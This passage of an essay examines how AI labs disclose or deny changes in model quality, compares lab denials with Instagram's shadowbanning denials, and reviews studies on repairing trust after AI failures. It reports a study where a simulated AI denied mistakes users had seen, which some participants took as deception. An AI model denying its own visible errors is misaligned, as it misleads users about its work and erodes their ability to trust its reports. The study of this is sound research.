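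Retirement schedules give users time to prepare for losing a model. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. In May 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT subscribers 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3, compared with 15 for GPT-4o. Anthropic explains that it retires models to free capacity for new ones, and acknowledges that this is hard on users who value a particular model and on researchers who need old models for comparison. It also warns that deprecated models, which it plans to retire, are "likely to be less reliable" than active ones. Anthropic doesn't specify whether this means more outages or worse answers, so users who suspect that labs let old models decline before replacing them might take the warning as confirmation.

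Staff replies are often the quickest explanation but the hardest to find later. Brunelle (2026), in *The Claude Coding Vibes Are Getting Worse*, complains that Anthropic changed its terms and policy pages without an official announcement when it stopped letting subscribers use their plans in other companies' programs. Some staff confirmed the change on social media. Staff replies can also contain information missing from official reports. Anthropic's incident report omitted Boris Cherny's finding, posted on Hacker News, that adaptive thinking had given some steps too little reasoning.

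In that report, Anthropic promised to explain product decisions through a new X account, @ClaudeDevs, and to post the same updates on GitHub. It used the account in June to explain the hidden limit in Fable 5. But in August, a user spotted the new effort scale in Claude Code before Anthropic had explained it.

### What a denial covers

Denials are also explanations, and users often take them to cover more than they do.

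| Statement | What it rules out | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| The model hasn't changed | Usually, new weights under the same name | New instructions, routing, effort level or context handling |
| The API is unaffected | A fault in the service that developers call directly | A worse product built on that service |
| We don't lower quality because of demand | Throttling at busy times | Accidents, and cuts made for speed |
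| We never intentionally degrade our models | A deliberate decision to make a model worse | Accidents, and trade-offs the lab thinks worthwhile |

The second statement caused confusion in April 2026. Anthropic said that the API "was not impacted" by its three changes, but Brunelle had complained a week earlier that changes to Claude Code affected even people who paid through the API. Both could be right, because Claude Code sent its own default effort level with each request, however the customer paid. Only programmers who called the API from other software were unaffected by the lower default.

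The last statement in the table comes from the same report, in which Anthropic also explained its decision to lower Claude Code's default effort and accept slightly lower quality. People read the report because a product they paid for had become worse, and many of them would have taken the statement to cover that product. Anthropic would probably reply that a default setting isn't a model, which is a fair reading of the word "models". The weights stayed the same, anyone using the command-line program could choose high effort, and most tasks finished much sooner.

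Less than seven weeks later, Anthropic released Fable 5 with its deliberate, hidden limit on help with frontier AI development. The April sentence was defensible when Anthropic published it, but it was no longer true without exception once Fable came out, because limiting a model's effectiveness on those requests is the same as degrading it. Users couldn't turn the limit off, so the reply about default settings doesn't work here. Anthropic could say that the limit was a narrow safeguard that appeared in a public document, and that the April sentence described what it was doing at the time and was not a promise, but "never" sounds like a commitment.

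In September 2025, Anthropic denied lowering quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. That denial has held up better, since it is limited to specific reasons and neither episode clearly contradicts it. But denying a motive does little for users who have claimed only that their results are worse. They want to know whether the lab has looked for a decline and what it found.

### Instagram and shadowbanning

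Social media companies faced similar complaints before AI labs did. Many influencers suspected Instagram of shadowbanning them, which means secretly hiding their posts from other people. Some had seen the number of people who found them through hashtags suddenly fall to almost nothing. In 2018 Instagram denied that shadowbanning existed, although it did hide recent posts under certain hashtags and filter out posts that broke its rules. According to The Conversation's *What is shadowbanning?*, platforms usually base such denials on a definition from 2001, while most admit to making some posts less visible.

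Cotter argues in *Shadowbanning is not a thing* that these denials were a form of "black box gaslighting", drawing on interviews with 17 influencers and on their online discussions. Because people assume that a company understands its own algorithm best, its denials can make users doubt what they have learned from experience and make its critics seem uninformed, whether or not the company intends this. One influencer and her colleagues had thought that Instagram was penalizing them for using the same set of hashtags on every photo, but after Instagram's denial she decided that shadowbanning probably wasn't real. Others stopped believing Instagram and relied more on each other.

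Some of this fits AI labs. When Cherny replied "This is false" to the claim that Anthropic had secretly nerfed Claude Code, he was disputing the secrecy and the motive, but users who had measured a decline could easily think he was denying the decline too. Fortune reported that some felt gaslit. However, Anthropic confirmed a decline and published detailed causes within weeks. Its tests had at first failed to reproduce the problem, so staff who doubted the complaints may have been sincere. AI users can also collect better evidence than influencers could, for example by saving session files or repeating a prompt through the API.

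Bug reports from labs can still sound like the excuses social media platforms have given. *Making sense of glitches* describes how platforms such as Instagram blamed disappearing accounts on "technical glitches". Anthropic's reports differ because they give dates, mechanisms and version numbers, which users can compare with their own records.

Cotter's idea also has to allow for correct denials. If a model hasn't changed, users should become less confident that it has, and treating every denial as gaslighting would make their theories impossible to disprove. A good denial also explains what users experienced. OpenAI found no single large fault in Codex, but it told users that long conversations and complicated setups were hurting their results.

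### How much explanation helps

In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) tested whether explaining an algorithm could restore trust after a disappointment. The 103 participants were taking an online course in which students graded each other's essays and an algorithm adjusted the grades for harsh, lenient or inaccurate graders. Some students saw only their final grade, some also read an explanation of how the algorithm made grades fairer, and some saw the final grade, the explanation and their peers' original grades. Students then rated their trust in the system from 0 to 6. Kizilcec counted students as disappointed if their final grade was more than two points below the grade they had given their own essay.

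| What students saw | Average trust, disappointed | Average trust, not disappointed |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and explanation | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, explanation and peers' original grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

With the explanation alone, disappointed students trusted the system as much as the others did. When they were also shown the original grades, they again trusted it less than the others. Kizilcec suggests that the extra figures confused people or drew their attention back to the unfair-looking result. The number "10" in Claude Code may have had a similar effect, since users saw a raw figure with no explanation of its scale.

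Three problems weaken the experiment's evidence that explanations restore trust. The gap closed partly because students who were not disappointed reported less trust when they read the explanation. Each version had only 30 to 39 students, divided by whether they were disappointed, so chance could have moved the average trust scores by several tenths of a point. One of the four questions behind the trust score asked how well students understood the grading, so an explanation could raise the score without making anyone think the system was fairer.

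Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, studied trust after an AI makes mistakes. They asked 300 people to judge whether a simulated AI had correctly identified shapes or animals, some familiar and some not. The AI was right 80% of the time in the first ten trials, 20% in the next ten and 80% in the last ten. Before the last ten, it gave some people an apology, a promise to improve, a denial of responsibility or news that its model had been updated, and gave the rest no message.

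People who were told about an update trusted the AI more afterward than people had at the start. Their ratings were about 0.7 points higher on a seven-point scale than those of people who saw no message, although the AI was equally accurate for both groups. An apology helped somewhat less, and a promise made little difference. Denial had the worst results, and some participants thought the AI was being deceptive when it denied mistakes they had seen. One person who was told about the update became less suspicious that the AI was giving wrong answers on purpose.

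The extra trust came from the announcement alone, so announcing an update after every wave of complaints would work equally well for a lab that had fixed nothing. The AI in this experiment also denied visible errors, whereas labs usually deny having changed something users can't see. Denial did better in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025), which found that it was best at preventing the loss of trust, while long explanations were best at repairing trust after a delivery robot failed. However, *AI Apology* (2024) cites a study in which explanations restored less trust than a statement of how the system would change.

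Trust helps users only if the system deserves it. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested whether people could recognize a bad update. The 280 participants corrected the moves of a simple game-playing agent, which then changed its strategy. Some watched the old and new versions play side by side on the board where they had just made corrections. Others watched them on a board chosen because the two versions' scores differed most there. When an update had made the agent worse overall, 42% of the first group's judgments were correct, compared with 72.7% of the second group's. The two groups were about equally satisfied with the explanations, so a lab that asked users whether they liked its release notes could miss such a difference.

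A lab could do something similar by publishing the tasks on which a new model does worst compared with the old one. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) gives a reason to do this even when a model has improved overall. Users gradually learn which of an AI's answers they can accept without checking. Suppose a new model completes 88 of 100 kinds of task, up from 80, but fails at five that the old model handled well. A programmer who has stopped checking those five will run into new errors, and an announcement that the model is better gives no warning of them.

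In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people to look for faulty or unfair answers from a chatbot. People's trust generally rose afterwards, whether or not they had found any. These were ordinary users. Power users who test a model on their own work may be harder to reassure, so letting them look for problems themselves may not be enough.

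### What distrustful users do

Some users start investigating every update. When Claude Code felt worse, Brunelle would look for what had changed and try to reverse it. In late March 2026, for example, Anthropic hid an option to clear the conversation before carrying out a plan, reasoning that users no longer needed it because the model could now take in so much text. Brunelle found the setting that restored the option, and Anthropic later turned it back on for everyone.

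Brunelle's reaction to Opus 4.7 shows that disclosure may come too late to restore trust. Anthropic announced that adaptive thinking would be the model's only thinking mode and said it did better than the old mode in internal tests. Brunelle read this and still called the change "yet another degradation". By then he had concluded that Anthropic was making the product worse because it couldn't meet demand, and he took each new change as further evidence.

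Other users keep an old version of a product to avoid unwanted changes, but they also miss bug fixes. A programmer who stopped updating Claude Code in early April 2026, for example, would have kept the idle-session bug that Anthropic fixed on April 10.

Users can also switch providers. Brunelle planned to try other companies' models and expected open models to catch up, at which point "Anthropic can't degrade those". He was right that nobody can secretly alter weights stored on a user's own computer. But running a model at home often requires quantization, the same rounding that users suspect labs of using. The model he mentioned, released that day, has 35 billion weights, which at 16 bits each are too large for an ordinary graphics card. A user who runs the model at home does know about the rounding and can choose how much to accept.

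Suspicion also gives people an easy explanation for their own mistakes. The Hacker News user who found two conflicting instruction files could have kept blaming Claude and never looked. A programmer who is sure the lab has nerfed the model has less reason to check for unclear instructions, and may have the same trouble after switching providers.

### The case for saying less

Labs have some good reasons for secrecy. People can use details of a safety filter to get around it, which was Anthropic's reason for hiding the limit in Fable 5. The same problem arises in content moderation. *The Democratic Perils of Hidden Moderation* (Blog of the APA, 2025) discusses philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's view that people have a right to know which rules apply to them. They need to know the rules to follow them and to challenge mistakes. But a lab can tell a user that a filter has acted without revealing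 exactly what triggered it, as Anthropic eventually did.

Protecting trade secrets is a stronger reason to withhold some technical details. Competitors could learn from a description of how a lab routes requests or serves a model cheaply, but they would learn much less from the name of the model that answered.

Disclosure can also spoil experiments. If a lab tells half its users that they are getting less reasoning, some will rate the answers lower for that reason alone. The lab could instead say in advance that it runs such tests and publish the details when each one ends. OpenAI already does part of this by telling users that it periodically adjusts thinking time based on experiments.

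Many users don't read notices, as Anthropic found when it lowered the default effort, and sending more could make this worse. This is a reason to send notices only for changes that affect answers and to keep the rest in a log that people can search when something seems wrong.

### Disclosures that would cost little

Labs could settle many arguments by labeling each answer with the exact model version, the effort level, a version number for the system prompt, and any switch to another model. With such a label, de6u99er could have seen whether a cheaper model had answered. Labs need most of this information to run the service, and publishing a prompt's version number doesn't reveal its contents. Users would still have to trust the lab to label answers honestly, but a false label would be much more serious than a vague statement on social media.

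A single log of changes to default settings would also help, if the lab updated it on the day of each change. Each entry could name the products affected, the part of the system that changed, and any loss of quality the lab expected. OpenAI's February 4 entry comes fairly close to this. If OpenAI had published it on January 10, subscribers would have known at once about the cuts to Standard and Light. The entry couldn't have covered Extended, because OpenAI hadn't meant to change that setting.

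To catch accidents, a lab could run the same private set of tasks every day in the product customers use and publish the scores with their margins of error. GardenBench shows that daily tests can be cheap, but a lab would need more tasks than it uses, including long sessions with breaks, to detect faults like those of spring 2026. When nothing had changed, the lab could also answer a rumor with months of results.
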